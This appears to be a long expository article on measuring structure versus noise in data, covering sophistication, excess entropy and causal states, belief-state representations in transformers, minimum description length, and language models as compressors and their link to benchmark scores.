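**Underfitting** occurs when the model is too general and the structure ends up in the random part. A universal machine can print any string if its input is the shortest program for that string. Used as a model, it has a fixed size, and the combined length of the model and its input is within a constant of K(x) for every string, so every string would have the same small sophistication. Most authors exclude this model by allowing only functions that halt on all inputs. Bloem and colleagues get around this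 restriction using a universal machine that stops each program after a number of steps set by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that only extremely long computations reach the limit. This machine halts on every input and treats ordinary strings exactly as the original does. They show that, for some reference machines, this model always determines the sophistication of an ordinary string.

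The same trick works with the set of all strings that a program of at most k bits can print within such a time limit. With the limit, a program can list the members and stop. Without it, the rule about halting excludes this set. Describing the set takes only k and some fixed instructions. For the English file from the first section, stating k would take about 20 bits. Spelling, vocabulary and grammar would all be in the file's shortest program, which the two-part code treats only as a position in a list. In the slides' terms, the dialogue and plot twists of a television broadcast would count as noise. Only information that took longer than the lifetime of the universe to unpack would count as structure.

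**Overfitting** is the opposite failure, in which the model absorbs the noise. The set containing only x always gives the shortest total, but it normally doesn't determine the sophistication because smaller models reach that total too. Bloem and colleagues show that some reference machines add an arbitrary fixed penalty to the total for every other model. If the slack is 20 bits and the penalty is 30, the model "strings with exactly 100 ones" gives a total of 504 bits, above the cut-off of 494. Only the set containing x is left, so the string's measured structure rises from 10 bits to 474. A string of coin flips would also count as all structure on this machine.

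Overfitting depends on a contrived machine, and a defender could answer that nobody would choose it. Underfitting is harder to dismiss, because the time-limited universal machine is a short and natural program in any language. If the slack is large enough to cover the bits this program adds, it becomes the model for every ordinary string that would otherwise need a larger one. *Two problems for sophistication* (2015) concludes that it may be impossible to quantify sophistication objectively. The slides add that the general argument is informal, and that the three researchers would be happy to be proved wrong.

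### Replies to the critique

Some of the trouble comes from the sharp cut-off. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) had already shown that a small change in the slack can greatly change the sophistication of some strings. The effect is milder in the common example, where a slack of 70 bits admits the three-bit model "at most 125 ones" and lowers the sophistication from 10 bits to 3.

Coarse sophistication replaces the cut-off with a penalty. Each model's score is its own size plus the number of bits by which its total exceeds K(x), and the lowest score wins:

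- all strings: 0 + 526 = 526
- at most 125 ones: 3 + 68 = 71
- exactly 100 ones: 10 + 0 = 10
- the string alone: 474 + 0 = 474

On the contrived machine with the 30-bit penalty, "exactly 100 ones" would score 40 + 30 = 70. That is worse than 10, but by a fixed amount, and the score no longer jumps to 474. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) goes further and proposes a version with no slack parameter.

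However, a penalty does not prevent underfitting. The time-limited universal machine is a small model with a small excess, so it still scores well for every ordinary string. The slides list underfitting as a fault of all known variants.

*Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) studies a simulated cup of coffee as the cream mixes in. It argues that sophistication is the cleanest available account of how interesting information differs from random information, but acknowledges that the measure is hard to use. Approximating it requires searching for a good model and, for each candidate, a short way to specify the data within it.

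A more practical reply is to restrict what counts as a model, for example by limiting its computing time. No real observer could run the time-limited universal machine for anywhere near its allowed time, so a realistic limit excludes it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proposes a measure, epiplexity, that uses this kind of restriction.

The other restriction is to fix a class of models before looking at the data. Vereshchagin and Shen discuss classes such as Hamming balls, each of which contains all the strings that differ from a central string in at most a given number of places. Their theorem that a simpler model can always replace an unnecessarily complex one has a version for restricted classes, but the proof is harder because the simpler model must also belong to the class.

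For a 1,000-bit string with 100 ones, the class could consist of the 1,001 sets "strings with k ones", for k from 0 to 1,000. Ten bits are enough to specify any of these sets, and the size of each is easy to calculate. The class contains no universal machine, and only the sets for all zeros and all ones have a single member. Within this class, the string has 10 bits of structure regardless of the programming language. Minimum description length methods also use a class and a code chosen by the statistician.

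How a string splits into a regular part and a random part depends on the class of models considered. Judged by the number of ones alone, the binary digits of π look like coin flips. This dependence is familiar from statistics, where researchers often choose a class of models first, as Vereshchagin and Vitányi note. A figure for the structure in a string is therefore incomplete unless it states which models were considered.

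Vereshchagin and Shen acknowledge that this theory differs from machine learning. Their scheme is meant to explain a single string of unknown origin, while in practice an investigator can often repeat an experiment, or cares more about predicting next month's oil prices than about finding a good model of past ones.

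## Structure in sequences: what longer context reveals

When data form a sequence, a natural way to restrict the models is to limit how many past symbols a prediction can depend on. An investigator can then raise the limit one symbol at a time and see how much the predictions improve.

### Entropy rate and excess entropy

Let H(L) be the entropy of blocks of L consecutive symbols, from a source whose statistics don't change over time. The difference

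h(L) = H(L) − H(L−1)

is the average uncertainty about a symbol for an observer who has seen the L − 1 symbols before it. Extra context cannot increase this uncertainty, so h(L) falls or stays level as L grows. Its limit, h, is the source's entropy rate. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, call h(L) the apparent entropy rate at length L, because it is how random the source looks to someone who examines only blocks of that length.

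At each length, the source looks more random than it is by h(L) − h. Adding up these differences gives the excess entropy:

E = Σ [h(L) − h], for L = 1, 2, 3, …

The same number is the mutual information between the past and the future, the number of bits the whole past gives about the whole future, so some authors call it predictive information. Crutchfield and Feldman also describe it as the "cost of amnesia", because an observer who suddenly loses track of the source faces E extra bits of uncertainty in total before predicting as well as they did.

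A coin that lands on one a tenth of the time has an entropy rate of 0.469 bits. Its output is far from uniform, but earlier flips don't help predict later ones, so h(L) equals the entropy rate from the first symbol onward and the excess entropy is zero.

### Two coin flips and their exclusive-or

Consider a source that emits two fair random bits, then their exclusive-or (0 if the bits are equal, 1 if they differ), and then repeats with two new bits. An observer who starts watching at an arbitrary moment sees a stream such as 011110101000, with nothing marking where the groups of three begin.

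Single symbols look random, since half of them are ones. Adjacent pairs also look random, because the exclusive-or of two fair bits is independent of either bit alone, which makes all four pairs equally common. The same holds for any two symbols at any distance, so a search for correlations between pairs will find nothing.

Triples are different because one that lines up with one of the source's groups (000, 011, 101 or 110) always has even parity, meaning an even number of ones. A triple that straddles two groups has even parity only half the time. One triple in three lines up, so the overall frequency of even parity is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. An observer who has seen two symbols can therefore guess the third correctly two times in three, and the uncertainty about it falls from 1 bit to 0.918 bits.

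| Symbols of context | Apparent bits per symbol |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 0.907 |
| 4 | 0.864 |
| unlimited | 0.667 |

The limit is 2/3 of a bit because an observer who knows the alignment needs one bit for each of the two random symbols and none for the third. Crutchfield and Feldman fitted the approach to this limit with an exponential curve, on which the remaining gap halves about every 3.3 symbols. No finite context closes the gap completely, since a long run of zeros, for example, is consistent with all three alignments.

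An observer limited to one symbol of context would conclude that this source is a fair coin, and would mistake regular behaviour worth a third of a bit per symbol for noise. Crutchfield and Feldman argue that any regularity an observer misses appears as randomness in the observer's estimate. An observer can miss regularity because its window is too short or because it has too little computing power.

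The excess entropy of this source comes to about 2.25 bits. Finding the alignment accounts for log2(3), or 1.58 bits. The other 0.67 arises because two blocks in three start partway through a group, and such a block contains one exclusive-or symbol that looks random because at least one of its inputs lies outside the block. (Crutchfield and Feldman give 2 bits, for the four possible pairs of random symbols. Their own definition gives the larger figure, since the observer has to find the alignment as well.)

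Two other sources in the same paper have an entropy rate of exactly 2/3 of a bit. One emits zeros and ones with equal probability, except after a zero, when it always emits a one. Its excess entropy is 0.25 bits, and one symbol of context is enough to predict it as well as possible. In the other, runs of ones between zeros always have an even length, and the excess entropy is about 0.9 bits. The three sources are equally unpredictable in the long run, but differ in how much an observer has to keep track of.

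### Causal states

If two different pasts lead to the same expectations about the future, a predictor doesn't need to distinguish them. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that James Crutchfield and others developed, groups all such pasts together, and each group is called a causal state. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) show in *Computational Mechanics* that these states form the smallest representation consistent with accurate prediction. The entropy of the causal states is the source's statistical complexity, C, the average number of bits of memory an ideal predictor needs.

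Once an observer has found the alignment, the exclusive-or source has five causal states:

- a group is about to begin (one third of the time);
- the first bit was 0, or it was 1 (one sixth each);
- the first two bits were equal, or they differed (one sixth each).

The statistical complexity is therefore 1/3 × log2(3) + 4 × 1/6 × log2(6), or about 2.25 bits. For this source it equals the excess entropy, but for other sources it can be much larger, because a predictor may have to store more information than the past shares with the future.

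The "simple nondeterministic source" is an extreme case. It has three hidden states, A, B and C. From A or C it moves to A or B with equal probability, and from B it either stays there or moves to C. It emits a 1 when it moves from B to C and a 0 otherwise. After a 1, the observer knows that the source is in C, but after each 0 that follows, it could be in A or B. The best prediction depends on how many zeros have appeared since the last 1. The chance of a 1 is 0 immediately after a 1, 1/4 after one zero, 1/3 after two, 3/8 after three, and so on towards 1/2. Each count is a separate causal state, so there are infinitely many, although three hidden states are enough to generate the data. The statistical complexity is about 2.71 bits, while the excess entropy is only about 0.15 bits.

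Statistical complexity plays roughly the same role for a source as sophistication does for a single string, but the two measure different things. Statistical complexity (C) is the amount of information a predictor has to remember if it already knows the rules. If a source endlessly repeats one fixed block of 1,024 random bits, its excess entropy and statistical complexity are both log2(1024) = 10 bits, enough to specify the current position in the block. A predictor that starts without the rules has to learn the block itself, which takes about a thousand bits.

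*Information Theory and Learning* (Nemenman, 2000) includes unknown rules in the calculation. It reports simulations of three chains of a billion "spins", each pointing up or down, which can be read as binary sequences. In the first chain, neighbouring spins influenced each other with a fixed strength. In the second, that strength changed to a new random value every 400,000 spins. The third also changed at that interval, but its spins influenced each other over long distances, with many separate strengths that weakened with distance.

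Plots of H(L) against L look like straight lines for all three chains, so their differences are hard to see. Nemenman subtracted the part proportional to L and found that the remainder was constant for the first chain, grew logarithmically for the second and grew as a power of L for the third. In the second chain, a longer block gives a more precise estimate of the current strength, which helps predict the rest of the stretch. More generally, when the rules have a fixed number of unknown parameters, the predictive information grows logarithmically, with a coefficient proportional to the number of parameters. Power-law growth indicates that there is always more to learn as the context gets longer. Nemenman saw hints that language may belong to this class.

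### Trading memory for prediction

Infinitely many causal states are impractical, and most of those in the three-state example hardly matter, because the predictions after ten zeros and after eleven are nearly identical. Still and Crutchfield (2007), in *Structure or Noise?*, use rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with compression when some error is acceptable, to decide which distinctions to keep. They assign each past to a model state R, possibly at random, so as to minimise

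I(past; R) + β × I(past; future | R)

The first term is the number of bits the model retains about the past. The second is the predictive information it misses, and β is the penalty per missed bit.

When β is small, the penalty for using memory outweighs any gain in prediction, so all pasts share a single state. As β increases, states split wherever the gain in prediction outweighs the penalty for the extra memory. In the limit of large β, the procedure recovers the causal states exactly. *Understanding and Designing Complex Systems* (2014) accordingly describes the causal states as the code that uses the least memory among the most accurate codes.

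Still and Crutchfield ran the procedure on the three-state source, using pasts of five symbols and futures of two. At those lengths, the exact model has six states.

| States | Bits retained about the past | Predictive information lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.92 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.43 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

They consider three states a good compromise, since smaller models lose considerably more predictive information and save little memory. Other sources have no such compromise. For a repeating sequence, each additional bit of memory adds exactly one bit of prediction, and for independent coin flips, memory doesn't improve prediction.

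The line between structure and noise therefore depends on β. The formula gives the best model for each value of β, but the investigator still has to choose a value or find a bend in the curve. The calculation also assumes that the true probabilities are known. With limited data, fine distinctions between pasts may be accidents of the sample, which caps the number of states worth having.

### English at ten thousand characters

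Shannon's human guessers had about a hundred characters of context. Scheibner and colleagues used language models to extend the measurement to about ten thousand characters. They ran OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B and a 1.7-billion-parameter model of their own on long documents from C4, a large collection of web pages, and recorded the average code length at each position. At a hundred characters, the results are within Shannon's bounds. After that, the code length keeps falling slowly, with no sign of levelling off at the longest contexts. Beyond a thousand characters, three of the four models agree almost perfectly.

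As context grows, the models become almost certain of a larger share of tokens, which accounts for about half the fall in their average uncertainty. The rest comes from slightly lower uncertainty about the other tokens. The decline also continues for English Wikipedia. Poetry has a higher code length and seems to reach a true plateau, although the researchers can't tell whether this reflects the poems themselves or the amount of poetry in the training data.

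Because code length is only an upper bound on the entropy, part of the decline could come from models that predict poorly from short contexts. The four models do differ considerably below a hundred characters. Scheibner and colleagues therefore also tested for structure without a language model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance, using about a billion samples, and calculated the mutual information. Most of it disappears within 5 to 10 characters, but in C4 a small remainder persists over thousands of characters, declining roughly as the distance to the power −0.12. This test can confirm structure but can't rule it out, since the exclusive-or source would score zero at every distance.

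The long decline has two possible explanations. Characters may depend directly on others thousands of places back, as when a name recurs. Or the whole text may share some hidden property, such as its subject or style, which a reader identifies more precisely as the text goes on. The second explanation resembles Nemenman's chains with unknown strengths. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) develops a version of it in which the slow decline at long context comes mainly from remaining uncertainty about the grammar that generated the text. This result assumes that the contribution of the known grammar has already levelled off. Scheibner and colleagues point out that if a shared property is the whole explanation, text with that property held fixed must have an entropy below half a bit per character.

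Long-range structure is also slow to learn. As the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained, its code length soon came close to its final value at short contexts but improved much more gradually at long ones. More context doesn't guarantee a better model. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, find that the size of the training set determines an optimal context length. Longer context can increase a model's divergence from the true distribution, even though it can't raise the entropy of the next token.

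### Belief states inside transformers

Code lengths measure how well a network predicts, but not whether it tracks anything like a causal state. Researchers can test this on small artificial sources, where they can calculate what an ideal predictor would track. This is the belief state, the probabilities of the source's hidden states given the symbols so far. The predictor updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each new symbol.

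In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol from such sources. They then used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the residual stream, the vector of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. For a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The regression recovered this fractal from a 64-dimensional residual stream. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of inputs and belief states, the recovered points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of the fitting.

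The exclusive-or source provides a harder test. The next symbol is equally unpredictable whether the first bit is 0 or 1, so a network that represented only its next prediction could treat the two cases alike. An ideal predictor has to distinguish them, because the symbol after next depends on the first bit. This source has 36 distinct belief states, including those in which the observer is still unsure of the alignment, and many of them give the same next-symbol prediction.

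The trained network did keep them apart. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of belief states and compared them with two sets of true distances. Distances between the correct belief states explained 95 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-symbol predictions explained 31 per cent. The whole arrangement appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers. For Mess3, beliefs and next-symbol predictions have the same geometry, so its more striking fractal is weaker evidence that the network represents anything beyond next-symbol predictions.

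The experiment didn't establish that the network uses these representations. Good prediction also doesn't require them to be linear, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the exclusive-or task perfectly without a linear representation. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines the mechanism and interprets attention, the operation that moves information between positions, as building up the belief state from earlier tokens.

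When a source has many independent parts, the number of joint hidden states multiplies with each part. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent three-state processes into single tokens, with a vocabulary of 433. Beliefs about the joint state vary in 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs about each part need only 10. Nothing in the tokens indicated that there were five parts. During training, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations fell to about 10, compared with 135 for a joint representation. Larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results. Early in training, networks also tended to represent beliefs about each part separately when the parts were not independent, even though this made their predictions worse. *Beliefs in feedback*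 (2026) extends the result to processes that influence each other, and reports that each belief can be steered individually by replacing it in the activations.

All of these networks were trained on the sources in question. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead tested six ready-made language models of up to 9 billion parameters. Each model received 20,000 symbols from a source as a prompt. Of the 40 sources, 30 were designed for the study and so were unlikely to appear in any training data. Prediction improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then levelled off. From that point, linear regression recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source.

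Activations from sequences with little or no memory also gave a surprisingly high R² for most families of sources, so the informative figure is the difference between the two R² values. This difference was positive for most sources and tended to be larger where theory predicted it would be. Balcells and colleagues also intervened directly, replacing the belief component at the last ten positions with one from a different history. The models' predictions shifted towards those appropriate to that history, while substituting a random belief had no such effect. However, the next-symbol prediction is itself part of the belief state, and it remains unclear whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

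Although Qwen3.5-9B had thousands of symbols available to it, it typically predicted only about as well as an ideal observer limited to the last three to five. For most combinations of model and source, a linear readout fitted to the intermediate activations predicted better than the model's final output, so the models' predictions did not reflect some of the structure they had extracted from the context.

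## Learning as compression

The calculations for sequences assumed that someone already knew the source's probabilities. A learner has to work out the rules from the same data it is trying to predict, and with enough rules it can fit any accidental pattern in that data. Compression guards against this because a rule is worth adopting only if it saves more bits in encoding the data than it takes to state.

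*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the idea of learning as compression from Shannon's coding theory to Jorma Rissanen's 1978 work on minimum description length (MDL). Matthew Mahoney proposed text compression as a test of machine intelligence in 1999, and the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress Wikipedia, followed in 2006. Language models then revived interest in the idea. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024), Jack Rae argued in 2023 that the ability to compress is closely related to the ability to generalise, and Ilya Sutskever used compression to explain why learning from unlabelled data works.

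### Choosing a model by total code length

MDL says to choose the model with the smallest total

L(model) + L(data | model)

This has the same form as Kolmogorov's two-part code, with the data encoded using the model's probabilities. Because the statistician chooses the class of models and their code in advance, both terms are easy to compute.

For the string of 1,000 bits with 100 ones in random places, the models can be coins with different biases. The statistician has to decide how precisely to state the bias. One bit is enough to state whether it lies in the lower or upper half of the range from 0 to 1, and five bits are enough to pick out one of 32 equal bands. The code then uses the middle of the chosen band as the probability of a one.

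| Bits for the bias | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 574 | 575 |
| 5 | 470 | 475 |
| 10 | 469 | 479 |
| 20 | 469 | 489 |

When a coin's bias is estimated from a thousand flips, specifying it to more than about five bits adds more to the description of the bias than it removes from the encoding of the flips. A thousand flips are too few to distinguish a bias of 0.1 from one of 0.1001, so the additional digits would only reflect chance.

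We can use the same sum to choose between kinds of model. Suppose another model lets the probability of a one depend on the previous bit, so it needs two numbers instead of one. On a randomly arranged string, it will fit slightly better by accident, saving less than a bit on average, but the second number takes several bits to write down, so the simpler model has the smaller total. If the ones came in long runs, the second number would save far more bits than it takes to write down.

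### The prequential code

Unlike a two-part code, which sends the model first, a prequential code (from "predictive" and "sequential") never sends the model. The sender and receiver agree on a learning rule, and the sender encodes each item using a prediction based on the earlier ones. Both then update their predictions in the same way, so these stay identical.

For a string of bits, the simplest such rule is Laplace's. It sets the probability that the next bit is a one at

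(ones so far + 1) / (bits so far + 2)

Each value of the first bit therefore has a probability of 1/2 and takes one bit to encode. If the first bit is a zero, the probability of another zero rises to 2/3, and a second zero takes 0.58 bits. Halfway through the common example, after 50 ones in the first 500 bits, the rule assigns a probability of 51/502 to a one. Encoding a zero then takes 0.15 bits, and encoding a one takes 3.3.

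To get the total, we multiply the probabilities of all 1,000 bits. The numerators for the ones are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, those for the zeros run from 1 to 900, and the denominators run from 2 to 1,001. The product is

100! × 900! / 1001! = 1 / (1001 × C(1000, 100))

Its code length is log2(1001) + log2 C(1000, 100), or 474 bits, whatever the arrangement of the 100 ones. This is exactly the length of the earlier description, which stated the number of ones and then the string's position in a list. The sender never transmits a count or a bias, but poor predictions, mostly near the beginning, add as many bits as stating the count would have.

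A neural network can replace Laplace's rule. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a network trained on batches of data. The encoder and decoder start with identical networks. The encoder uses its current network's probabilities to encode the next batch, the decoder decodes it, and both train their networks on it. If P_t is the network after t updates, the batch X_t takes log2(1/P_t(X_t)) bits, so the total code length is the area under the training loss curve. The decoder ends up with both the data and the trained network.

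On average, that area splits into two sums. If the batches come from a distribution P*,

E[code length] = Σ H(X_t) + Σ E[KL(P* ‖ P_t)]

The length of the compressed data, like a language model's loss, is the sum of the data's entropy and the KL divergence, or approximation error. The entropy grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the accumulated approximation error grows more and more slowly as the network improves.

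For 1,000 flips of a coin that comes up 1 a tenth of the time, a code based on Laplace's rule uses 469 bits for entropy and about 5 for approximation error, of which about 3 come from the first hundred flips. Stating the exact number of 1s takes 10 bits, but knowing it saves about 5 bits on encoding their positions. For a million flips, the entropy is about 469,000 bits and the approximation error about 10. The part of the code that reflects learning is tiny, although the learner's estimate of the bias is now very accurate.

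Ray Solomonoff's predictor extends this approach to every computable rule. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a weighted mixture of all predictors that a program can implement. A predictor whose program is L bits long gets a weight of 2^(−L). The mixture therefore gives any data at least 2^(−L) times the probability that predictor gives it, so the mixture's code is at most L bits longer than the predictor's. If a 200-bit program predicts a source well, the mixture will match it to within 200 bits in total, however long the data continue. No computer can run the full mixture, but the bound supports treating learning as compression, because it shows that a learner that favours short programs will predict well whenever some short program does.

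### Why a short code limits error on new data

A model can score well on its training data by luck or by memorising them. A short code for the model limits how much either can have contributed to the score.

If someone chooses a spam filter before collecting n independent examples, its error rate on them will probably be close to its true error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the observed rate is more than ε below the true rate is at most e^(−2nε²). Training the filter on the same examples undermines this argument, because training searches a huge number of models for one with a low error rate on those examples, and some will have one by chance.

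Code lengths repair it. Before seeing the data, choose a prefix code for the models, and allow a model whose code has L bits a failure probability of δ × 2^(−L). By the Kraft inequality, these probabilities add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model therefore satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With a million examples and δ at one per cent, a model with a 10,000-bit code has a true error at most 6 percentage points above its training error. For a million-bit code the margin is 59 points, which is useless for a two-way choice. Storing the right answers to a million examples split evenly between two classes takes about a million bits, so the bound guarantees nothing useful for a model that memorises them.

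The guarantee covers only new data from the same distribution, and failing to find a short code for a model doesn't show that the model will generalise badly. Language models require a more elaborate version of the guarantee, because their losses have no fixed upper limit and neighbouring tokens aren't independent. The harder problem is finding a short enough code. Qiu and colleagues point out that reducing the precision of the parameters still gives a code whose length grows with the number of parameters, regardless of how much the model has learned. They propose a much shorter code, called requential coding.

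### Language models as compressors

Arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to produce a compressed file. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the part that belongs to the actual symbol, and divides that part in turn for the next symbol. In an example from Delétang and colleagues, the text is AIXI and the model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the first interval runs from 0 to 0.45. The model then gives I a probability of 0.6, which narrows the interval to between 0.09 and 0.36. After four letters the interval runs from 0.322 to 0.341, and the seven bits 0101010 are enough to identify it. As ordinary text, the four letters would take 32 bits.

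The width of the final interval is the probability the model assigns to the whole text, so a text with high probability needs few bits. Rounding adds at most two bits to the whole message.

Delétang and colleagues applied this to Chinchilla, a family of language models from Google DeepMind. They gave the models a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches, recorded speech and random data, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. They also tested small transformers that they had trained on Wikipedia alone. Their main results give these compressed sizes, as percentages of the original:

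| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a general file compressor | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |

The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla better figures, 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 per cent for speech. The best results from formats designed for these data were 58.5 per cent for images, with PNG, and 30.3 per cent for speech, with FLAC. Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, so it had to learn the regularities of pixels and sound waves from the earlier part of each piece. Its compression improved over the 2,048 bytes with no change to its parameters, much as Laplace's rule is a fixed procedure whose predictions adapt to the data. The small transformer had learned only the patterns of Wikipedia. It gave high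 probability to text that didn't appear, which doubled the size of everything else.

These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so a two-part code for one gigabyte of Wikipedia is about 140 times the size of the original. The 3.2-million-parameter transformer still compresses Wikipedia to 17.7 per cent of its original size with the parameters included. For any amount of data, the total size increases once the model grows past a certain point. A prequential code would include the training script instead of the parameters, but the receiver would have to repeat the whole training run.

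Language models have kept their advantage in compressing text. *Know Your Limits* (2025) calls large ones "by far the most effective" language compressors. However, the title claim of Delétang and colleagues' *Language Modeling Is Compression* has needed a correction. They also used the compressor gzip to predict text, by checking how much each possible next byte lengthened the compressed file. Its continuations of a Wikipedia article were gibberish.

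Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, explain why converting a compressor into a predictor can fail. One reason is that a compressed file grows by whole bits, so the implied probabilities are rounded to be in proportion to powers of two. For a source that emits 0 with probability 0.6, they are wrong at every step. A deeper problem is that the compressor may not preserve alphabetical order. The paper proves that an efficient compressor yields an equally good efficient predictor if it preserves this order, meaning that whenever one text comes before another, so does its compressed version. Without that property the conversion can fail badly, assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most cryptographers believe.

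Good prediction always gives good compression, but the reverse isn't always true. For example, a file might contain a long run of pseudorandom bits followed by the short seed that generated them. A compressor can store only the seed, because the decompressor can regenerate the bits from it. A next-symbol predictor reaches the pseudorandom bits before the seed, so it needs about one bit for each of them.

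### Compression and benchmark scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models that compress text better are also more capable. They compared 31 publicly available models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. For each area, they collected about 100 million characters of recent web text, code or mathematical papers that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They then measured the average number of bits per character each model needed to encode this text, giving every model the same length of context. The correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line.

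The relationship between benchmark scores and compression depended on the text being compressed. It was much weaker when mathematics scores were compared with the compression of general web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. The mathematics fit also excluded the Qwen models, because they appeared to have seen benchmark problems in training and scored above the fitted line.

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found no clear correlation when they repeated the coding comparison with newer models. Some of these models lost marks for badly formatted answers, so the researchers gave each one brief extra training on format. They also added tests in several programming languages and on tasks such as repairing and explaining code. The relationship then reappeared, but as a curve. The logarithm of the score rose linearly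 as bits per character fell, with a correlation of −0.956, so each equal reduction in bits per character multiplied the score by the same factor. They suggest that the earlier straight line was one end of this curve.

The shape of the relationship is less certain than the trend. Xuyang and colleagues report an error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for the linear one, but the two errors aren't directly comparable if one is in logarithms of scores and the other in scores. The fit was also looser for individual tasks and for the database language SQL.

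### Is compression intelligence?

One objection to measuring intelligence by compression is that most of the bits in a well-compressed file are noise. If the floor estimated in the first section is right, 93 per cent of Kimi-K2-Base's code length is unpredictable for any model with that much context, so a raw compression score mainly measures the noise in the data. Chinchilla compresses Wikipedia to 8.3 per cent of its original size and images to 48.0 per cent, but this doesn't show that it has learned six times as much about text, because pixels contain more noise.

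The noise cancels, however, when two models compress the same data, because the entropy is the same for both. Mazor and colleagues show formally that the difference between the models' expected losses therefore equals the difference between their KL divergences. Small differences in compression can reflect large differences in what models have failed to learn. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss is only 7 per cent higher than Kimi's, but on the same estimate of the entropy it is about twice as far from the best possible prediction (0.089 bits per byte against 0.045).

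This answers the objection for comparisons between models, given enough data. The cancellation is exact only on average, so chance can favour either model in a short sample. Huang and colleagues found that the correlation between compression and scores on knowledge benchmarks strengthened as they used more text and levelled off at around three million characters.

The correlation between compression and benchmark scores doesn't establish that compression is intelligence. The divergence weights every bit equally, whether a model saves it by predicting a web page's standard footer or the next step of a proof, which is probably why the choice of text mattered so much in Huang's results. Larger models with more training also tend to do better at both compression and benchmarks, so the correlation alone can't show that one produces the other.

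Fine-tuning is an even clearer counterexample, because it can make a model more useful while making it worse at compression. Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which have not yet been trained to answer requests. They note that fine-tuned models no longer work as general-purpose compressors, because they model answers to questions rather than arbitrary text. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that among base models the better compressor of relevant, unseen text usually has higher benchmark scores.

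### Simple need not mean short

Short codes guarantee generalisation. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, nevertheless gives a reason to doubt that neural networks generalise because training favours short descriptions.

A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all possible parameter settings. A setting surrounded by many others that predict almost as well carries more weight than an isolated one. With n observations, the total cost of a region of settings is approximately

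n × loss + λ log n

The learning coefficient λ measures complexity, and it is smaller where the loss rises more slowly around the best parameter setting. In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters. A coin's bias is a single parameter, so describing it takes ½ log2(1000), or about 5 bits, which agrees with the best precision in the MDL example. In neural networks, many changes to the parameters can leave the predictions almost unchanged, so counting parameters does not give λ.

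For a computer program, λ can depend on error correction as well as length. Suppose a machine reads each symbol of the program many times, and misreads a given symbol with a small probability ε each time. If one misreading is enough to change the output, the loss grows like ε². If the program can recover from one misreading but not two, the loss grows like ε⁴, which is much flatter near zero. With a million observations, each symbol of the first kind adds ½ log2(1,000,000), or about 10 bits, to the description length, and each symbol of the second kind adds half as much. If these amounts simply add up, a program with fifteen error-protected symbols counts as simpler than one with ten unprotected symbols, because it needs about 75 bits rather than 100.

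A supporter of MDL can accept this, because a code that states each parameter only as precisely as the predictions require would also give flat regions shorter descriptions. But the argument does rule out measuring a network's simplicity by the length of the program it implements or by its number of parameters. The argument applies to Bayesian learners, and researchers don't yet know how closely the solutions favored by gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, match those favored by Bayesian learning.

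## What looks like noise to an observer with limited computation

A short description of data helps a learner only if the learner can find it. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for the difficulty of finding it, which matters a lot for data produced by a cipher. Encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key and joining the results produces bits that look random. JAX, a software library for machine learning, generates random numbers this way, according to *From Entropy to Epiplexity*.

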